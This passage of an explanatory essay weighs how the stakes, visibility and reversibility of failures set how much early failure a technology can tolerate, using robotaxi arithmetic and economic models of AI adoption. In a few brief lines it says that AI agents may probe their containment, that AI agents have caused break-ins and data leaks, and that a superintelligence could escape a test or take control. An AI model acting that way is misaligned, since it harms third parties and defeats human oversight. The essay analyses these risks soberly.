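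Anthropic's approach has the same weakness. Bowman admits that aligning even a human-level model could be extremely slow and expensive, with developers discarding large parts of a costly training run each time they find a problem. In that case, he writes, the approach can succeed only if competitors and regulators give developers the time the work requires.

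## How the stakes set the tolerance for early failure

A developer who releases an imperfect technology accepts some failures now in the hope of having fewer later. The number worth accepting depends on how much harm each failure does, how much people learn from it, and whether they can try again. Economists and political scientists have argued about this trade-off for decades, mainly about whether people learn more by waiting or by using the technology.

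### An invented robotaxi service

Suppose that people use a technology n times while it is still unreliable and N times after it has improved. Each use brings a benefit b, and each failure costs L. An early use fails with probability p, and a later one with the lower probability p′. The whole programme is then worth, on average,

n(b − pL) + N(b − p′L)

Suppose each ride in a robotaxi service is worth $10 and the only kind of failure is a fatal crash, which costs $10 million.

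| | Early rides | Later rides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of rides | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Chance of a fatal crash per ride | 2 in a million | 0.5 in a million |
| Average cost of crashes per ride | $20 | $5 |
| Average value of a ride after that cost | −$10 | $5 |
| Total value | −$1 million | $500 million |
| Fatal crashes expected | 0.2 | 50 |

An early loss of $1 million makes possible a later gain of $500 million. By this formula, the programme would be worthwhile even with far more dangerous early cars. It breaks even at an early rate of about 501 fatal crashes per million rides, or one in 2,000. At that rate, the first 100,000 rides would include about 50 fatal crashes. Few people would consider that acceptable, which suggests that the formula leaves out something important.

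The calculation also assumes that the early rides cause the improvement. If the company could learn the same lessons from a simulator, the early loss would bring no benefit. If the crash rate never fell and the service continued, the 100 million later rides would lose $1 billion. To break even, a company needs at least a 67% chance of improvement if it would continue regardless, but only a 0.2% chance if it would stop when the cars didn't improve.

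Being willing to stop is therefore extremely valuable, but the company has to know when to stop. Even at the original crash rate, 100,000 rides have an 82% chance of including no fatal crash, so a clean record over that many rides is weak evidence that the cars have improved. Rides break even at one fatal crash per million, and the company would need about 3 million rides without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that the cars are safer than that. If the cars had not improved, 3 million rides would lose $30 million, which is small compared with the possible gain.

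### When a failure ends the programme

Suppose any fatal crash during the first 100,000 rides ends the imaginary service, much as single crashes helped to end Uber's and Cruise's programmes. The service then has an 82% chance of reaching the later rides, so its value falls from $499 million to about $408 million.

That drop is modest, but it makes early caution much more valuable. In the original example, halving the early crash rate before launch is worth $1 million. If a crash would end the service, halving the rate is worth about $44 million, because it also protects the later gain. The company should therefore do much more testing before its first ride.

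If a fatal crash at any time would end the service, it would provide an average of only about 2 million of the 100 million later rides, and the programme would be worth about $7 million. A public that never tolerated a fatal crash would lose nearly all the benefit of a worthwhile service. The loss is smaller if other companies carry on, as Waymo did after Cruise's crash.

### When a failure ends everything

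If a single failure would kill everyone, any improvement has to come from near misses, smaller failures or theory. The improved rate of 0.5 in a million would also be far too high, because 100 million uses would bring 50 failures on average. For a 99% chance of surviving all 100 million uses, the risk per use would have to be about one in 10 billion, which is 5,000 times lower than the improved rate.

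A failure that kills everyone also has a much higher cost. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each gives $80 quadrillion, not counting anyone who might have been born later. The later robotaxi rides bring $1 billion in benefits before subtracting the cost of crashes. A benefit of that size would justify a total risk of killing everyone of at most one in 80 million. Even $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, would justify a risk of at most one in 800.

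These figures should not be taken literally, because economists base the value of a life on what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves, which is a poor guide to the loss from extinction. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases would also put the benefit much higher and might accept more risk, but they would be accepting it on behalf of everyone else.

### Who bears the loss

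The formula adds up gains and losses as if they all happened to one person. In the robotaxi example, millions of passengers gain a little and a few people die, perhaps including pedestrians who never wanted a robotaxi. The total would be the same if every victim were a volunteer who knew the risk, but most people would judge that programme very differently.

Who bears the losses also affects what companies do. Suppose the robotaxi company collects the full $10 benefit in fares but pays only a tenth of the cost of each crash. At the early crash rate, it makes $8 per ride while society loses $10, so it has no financial reason to stop. Cutting the crash rate to 0.5 in a million is worth $15 per ride to society but only $1.50 to the company, so it has too little reason to improve its cars.

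Another weakness is that people can only count the harms they know about. A calculation done in 1925 would have strongly favoured leaded petrol, because most of its harm was still invisible.

### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought societies were becoming too afraid of early failures. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", the principle that nobody should introduce a technology before solving the problems it will create. He objected that people usually discover those problems by trying the technology. Accepting small dangers can help people avoid larger ones, he argued, whereas a rule that forbids any trial with the slightest chance of harm prevents all change.

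Caution can also backfire. Wildavsky argued, according to a summary by Contemporary Thinkers, that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead people to replace it with one they know much less about. Requiring everyone to follow today's safest practice can also stop them from finding a safer one.

Wildavsky (1979) held to this view after the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written four days after the accident began, he denied that it had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". The near miss at Davis-Besse only partly supports him, because although it offered a lesson with little harm, that lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

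Wildavsky preferred resilience, by which he meant learning from errors how to recover in better shape. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm instead. That exception covers most of the difficult cases, including reactors and superintelligence, so his preference for trial and error doesn't settle them. The case for trial and error is most persuasive for technologies whose failures are small, visible and easy to correct.

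### Morone and Woodhouse's precautions

Morone and Woodhouse, also political scientists, looked for a way to keep learning when an error might be catastrophic. They argue that ordinary trial and error works well only when errors are bearable and clear information about them arrives fairly soon.

Pesticides sometimes met both conditions. American beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after farmers began using chemical pesticides in the 1870s. Simple tests confirmed the cause, and orchardists learned to delay spraying until their trees had finished blossoming. But persuasive evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.

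When either condition fails, Morone and Woodhouse recommend the following approach:

1. Start with precautions strict enough for the worst plausible outcome.
2. Test the most serious dangers first, and monitor what happens in use.
3. Tighten the precautions if the danger is worse than expected, and relax them if it is smaller.

Their best example is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s people feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories and cause epidemics. Regulators banned the riskiest experiments and required containment for the rest, matched to their risk. Researchers tested worst-case scenarios, focusing on the bacterium used in most experiments. As the tests and thousands of ordinary experiments showed no harm, regulators gradually relaxed the rules, although some critics thought they did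 so too quickly.

Morone and Woodhouse call this the easiest of their five cases because scientists could contain the bacteria and test the danger directly. Reactors are harder because a meltdown could follow many different courses, so even several deliberate meltdowns might not teach engineers enough to justify the risk. No one can test a dangerous change to the global atmosphere on a realistic scale.

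OpenAI's rules on faces in DALL·E 2 followed a similar order. The approach suits AI agents less well because an agent, unlike a bacterium, may look for weaknesses in its containment.

Morone and Woodhouse have no general solution for decisions where errors are severe and feedback is missing. More careful analysis needs information that people lack in these cases. They found simulation the most useful practice. Pilots and air traffic controllers use it to train for emergencies, and it helped Apollo 11's controllers too, but it works only if the trainers can imagine the emergency beforehand.

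### Collingridge's other remedies

David Collingridge's dilemma of control, published in 1980, is a warning against waiting too long. Readers often reduce his advice to looking for errors and choosing technologies that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he made several other suggestions.

One was to keep several technical options open, so that nobody has to rely on a single technology. Another was to make a technology's performance less sensitive to errors. He also thought knowledge of similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes before they understood the new technology in detail.

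A system of many small units also leaves more room for change than a system of a few large, specialised ones. Software complicates this advice, because thousands of separate robotaxis or millions of chatbot users may depend on the same release. A staged release keeps them partly separate for a while.

### Arrow and Fisher on the value of waiting

The economists Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that irreversibility can be a reason to wait even for someone who isn't averse to risk. They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will later value it in its wild state.

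Suppose that developing a valley now would bring in $1 million over the next ten years. After that, development turns out to be worth either $10 million more than wilderness or $8 million less, with equal probability. Developing now is worth

$1 million + (½ × $10 million) − (½ × $8 million) = $2 million

Developing now would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But someone who waits ten years, learns which case is true and develops only in the good case can expect half of $10 million, or $5 million. Waiting is better even though it gives up the first $1 million.

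Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Someone who waited but learned nothing could expect only $1 million from developing the valley later, so the information is worth $4 million. The OECD explains that this value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn all being present.

The result also depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If people learned nothing by waiting, developing now would be worth $2 million and waiting only $1 million. Developing a small part of the valley might be the best first step if people could learn from it.

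### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply a similar argument to generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. Some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back.

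Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will happen at some point. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster is therefore mildly good news. After t years without one, the probability that it is still to come is

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

This falls to about 8% after 20 years, 3% after 40 and 1% after 60. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

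In the model, the old technology's productivity grows by 2% a year. If the new one's grows by 2.6%, adoption should take about 40 years to reach every sector. If it grows by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress delays full adoption because of the model's assumption that a more powerful technology also does more damage. But it also brings the first adoptions forward. By the model's formula, they should come after about 9 years instead of 18.

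The dates are only illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling experts' median estimate of AI's existential risk, to account for less extreme harms as well. They also assume that the two technologies start out equally productive, so there is little to gain from switching in the early years. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values they use.

Their conclusion about companies is more robust. A company that pays for only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, just as the robotaxi company with limited liability had no financial reason to stop. In their example, companies in the most dangerous sectors adopt it about 12 years too soon when productivity grows by 2.6%.

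Sectors can also adopt AI in the wrong order. For example, a social network might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. A single tax on using AI would delay every company but would not make the most harmful uses come last. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxes that vary by sector, or a rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely while high-risk ones wait until a set date.

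### Gans's reply

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the harms of AI at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows that the assumption matters a great deal. If people have to use AI to discover its harms, they may learn nothing by waiting.

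His model has two periods. Using AI throughout the economy brings a benefit b in each period, but if AI is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so using it everywhere would show for certain whether it is harmful.

Suppose first that people can stop using AI if it proves harmful. If μ is the probability that it is harmful and δ is the weight given to the second period, full use is worth

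b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period, and the last is the benefit of continuing if AI turns out to be safe. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, using AI without any chance to learn is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If people can learn from use and stop if it proves harmful, the threshold rises to about 39%.

If adoption is irreversible, wide use reveals the harm but also makes it permanent. The table shows what share of the economy should use AI in the first period.

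| Probability that AI is harmful | No chance to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These shares come from maximising the payoffs in Gans's 2024 manuscript directly, because some of its printed formulas contain algebra errors. When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimist more cautious, but it may lead a moderate pessimist to try AI on a limited scale.

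The better assumption depends on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. A developer can measure a model's hacking ability in a laboratory, although OpenAI's test in July 2026 showed that such testing may not be safe either.

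Gans's model probably overestimates how much people learn from very wide use, because they often learn most of it early. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 30,000 users has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Releasing it to 500 million people would make detection only slightly more likely, but would seriously harm about 50,000. In practice, Gans seems to favour a middle course. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, he calls for more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

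The model also depends on people being able to observe a harm before the next decision. Wide use of leaded petrol increased the damage long before people learned from it. Gans is also mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation, which he considers similar to those of earlier information technology. His argument for faster adoption doesn't extend to a failure that nobody would survive.

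The two sides disagree less than their main claims suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might help people learn, and that trying AI in a few sectors might therefore be worthwhile. The two sides still disagree about how much people can learn without wide use, and the answer may well depend on the harm.

### The cases compared

The table separates ugly images from sexualised images of real people because the same model can produce both, with very different stakes.

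| Case | Cost of a failure | Who bears it | Is it noticed? | Time to correct | Can it be undone? | Number of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaded petrol | A small loss of IQ for each of millions of children | Mostly people who had no choice | After decades | About 50 years to the first US health-based limit | The exposure can; most of the injury can't | One long exposure for each child |
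| Ugly image | A few seconds | The user | At once | Seconds | Yes | Millions a day |
| Sexualised image of a real person | Humiliation and abuse | The person shown | Often not by the victim | 11 days to Grok's first restriction | Not once people have copied it | About 270,000 a day on Grok, by one estimate |
| Self-driving car | Anything from a delay to a death | Passengers and other road users | Crashes usually; traffic violations less reliably | Weeks to more than a year | The software can; a death can't | Millions of miles a week |
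| Test rocket | A vehicle, and sometimes damage from debris | Mostly the company | At once | Weeks to months | Usually, by building another | 15 full Starship flights by mid-November 2026 |
| Space probe | The mission | The space agency and its scientists | Usually, but the cause may stay uncertain | Years, on a later mission | Rarely | Usually one |
| Nuclear reactor | Evacuation and contamination for decades | Mostly people living nearby | Accidents at once; near misses may go unreported | Weeks to years | Only partly | Three severe accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years |
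| Chatbot | Anything from a bad answer to alleged deaths | Users and sometimes strangers | Common faults within days; rare ones may go unseen | About five days for the GPT-4o update | The update can; a death can't | Hundreds of millions of users a week |
| AI agent | Break-ins and leaked data | Other organisations and their customers | By the victim first, in July 2026 | Weeks | Access can; a leak can't | About 1,200 agents on one message board |
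| Superintelligence | Possibly everyone's life or freedom | Everyone | Possibly too late | Possibly never | No, if it takes control for good | Possibly one that matters |

Making many attempts helps only when someone can detect the failures and connect them to a cause. SpaceX has flown the full Starship far fewer times than people have used image generators, but each flight gives engineers a lot of data, and they usually know at once if something has gone wrong. Millions of children were exposed to leaded petrol, yet their doctors learned very little from this for decades.

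Whether a correction is fast enough depends mainly on how fast the harm grows. Eleven days would be very quick for correcting a reactor design, but it was slow for correcting Grok.

### Why pictures came before driving

Image generators and self-driving cars both use AI models that learn from examples and make strange mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Companies could release image generators while many of their pictures were still poor, because the stakes are lower and a much higher failure rate is acceptable than for self-driving cars.

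Suppose a usable picture from an image generator is worth $1 and each attempt costs 5 cents in fees and time. The generator is worth using even if 95% of its pictures are useless. Robotaxi rides at $10 each break even only if no more than one in a million ends in a $10 million crash. The acceptable failure rate is about 950,000 times higher for the pictures, even if the underlying models are equally good.

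An image generator can also take several seconds to produce a picture, whereas a car must choose an action within a fraction of a second, using only the computer it carries.

Engineers can make a self-driving car safer by having it slow down or stop in uncertain situations. But a taxi that stops too often isn't very useful and can create danger, as Waymo's cars did during San Francisco's power cut.

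The tolerance for early failure depends on the use as well as on the model. An image generator may be ready to draw landscapes but not to edit photographs of strangers. A language model that drafts emails for someone to check can make many mistakes safely. The same model needs to be far more reliable if it sends the emails itself, and more reliable still if it can change a hospital's computer systems.

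Developers can often lower the stakes as well as the failure rate. SpaceX flies prototype rockets over the sea without a crew so that they can hurt fewer people while the engineers learn, even though this doesn't make the rockets more reliable. This approach works only if the test stays contained, and a superintelligence might find a way out.
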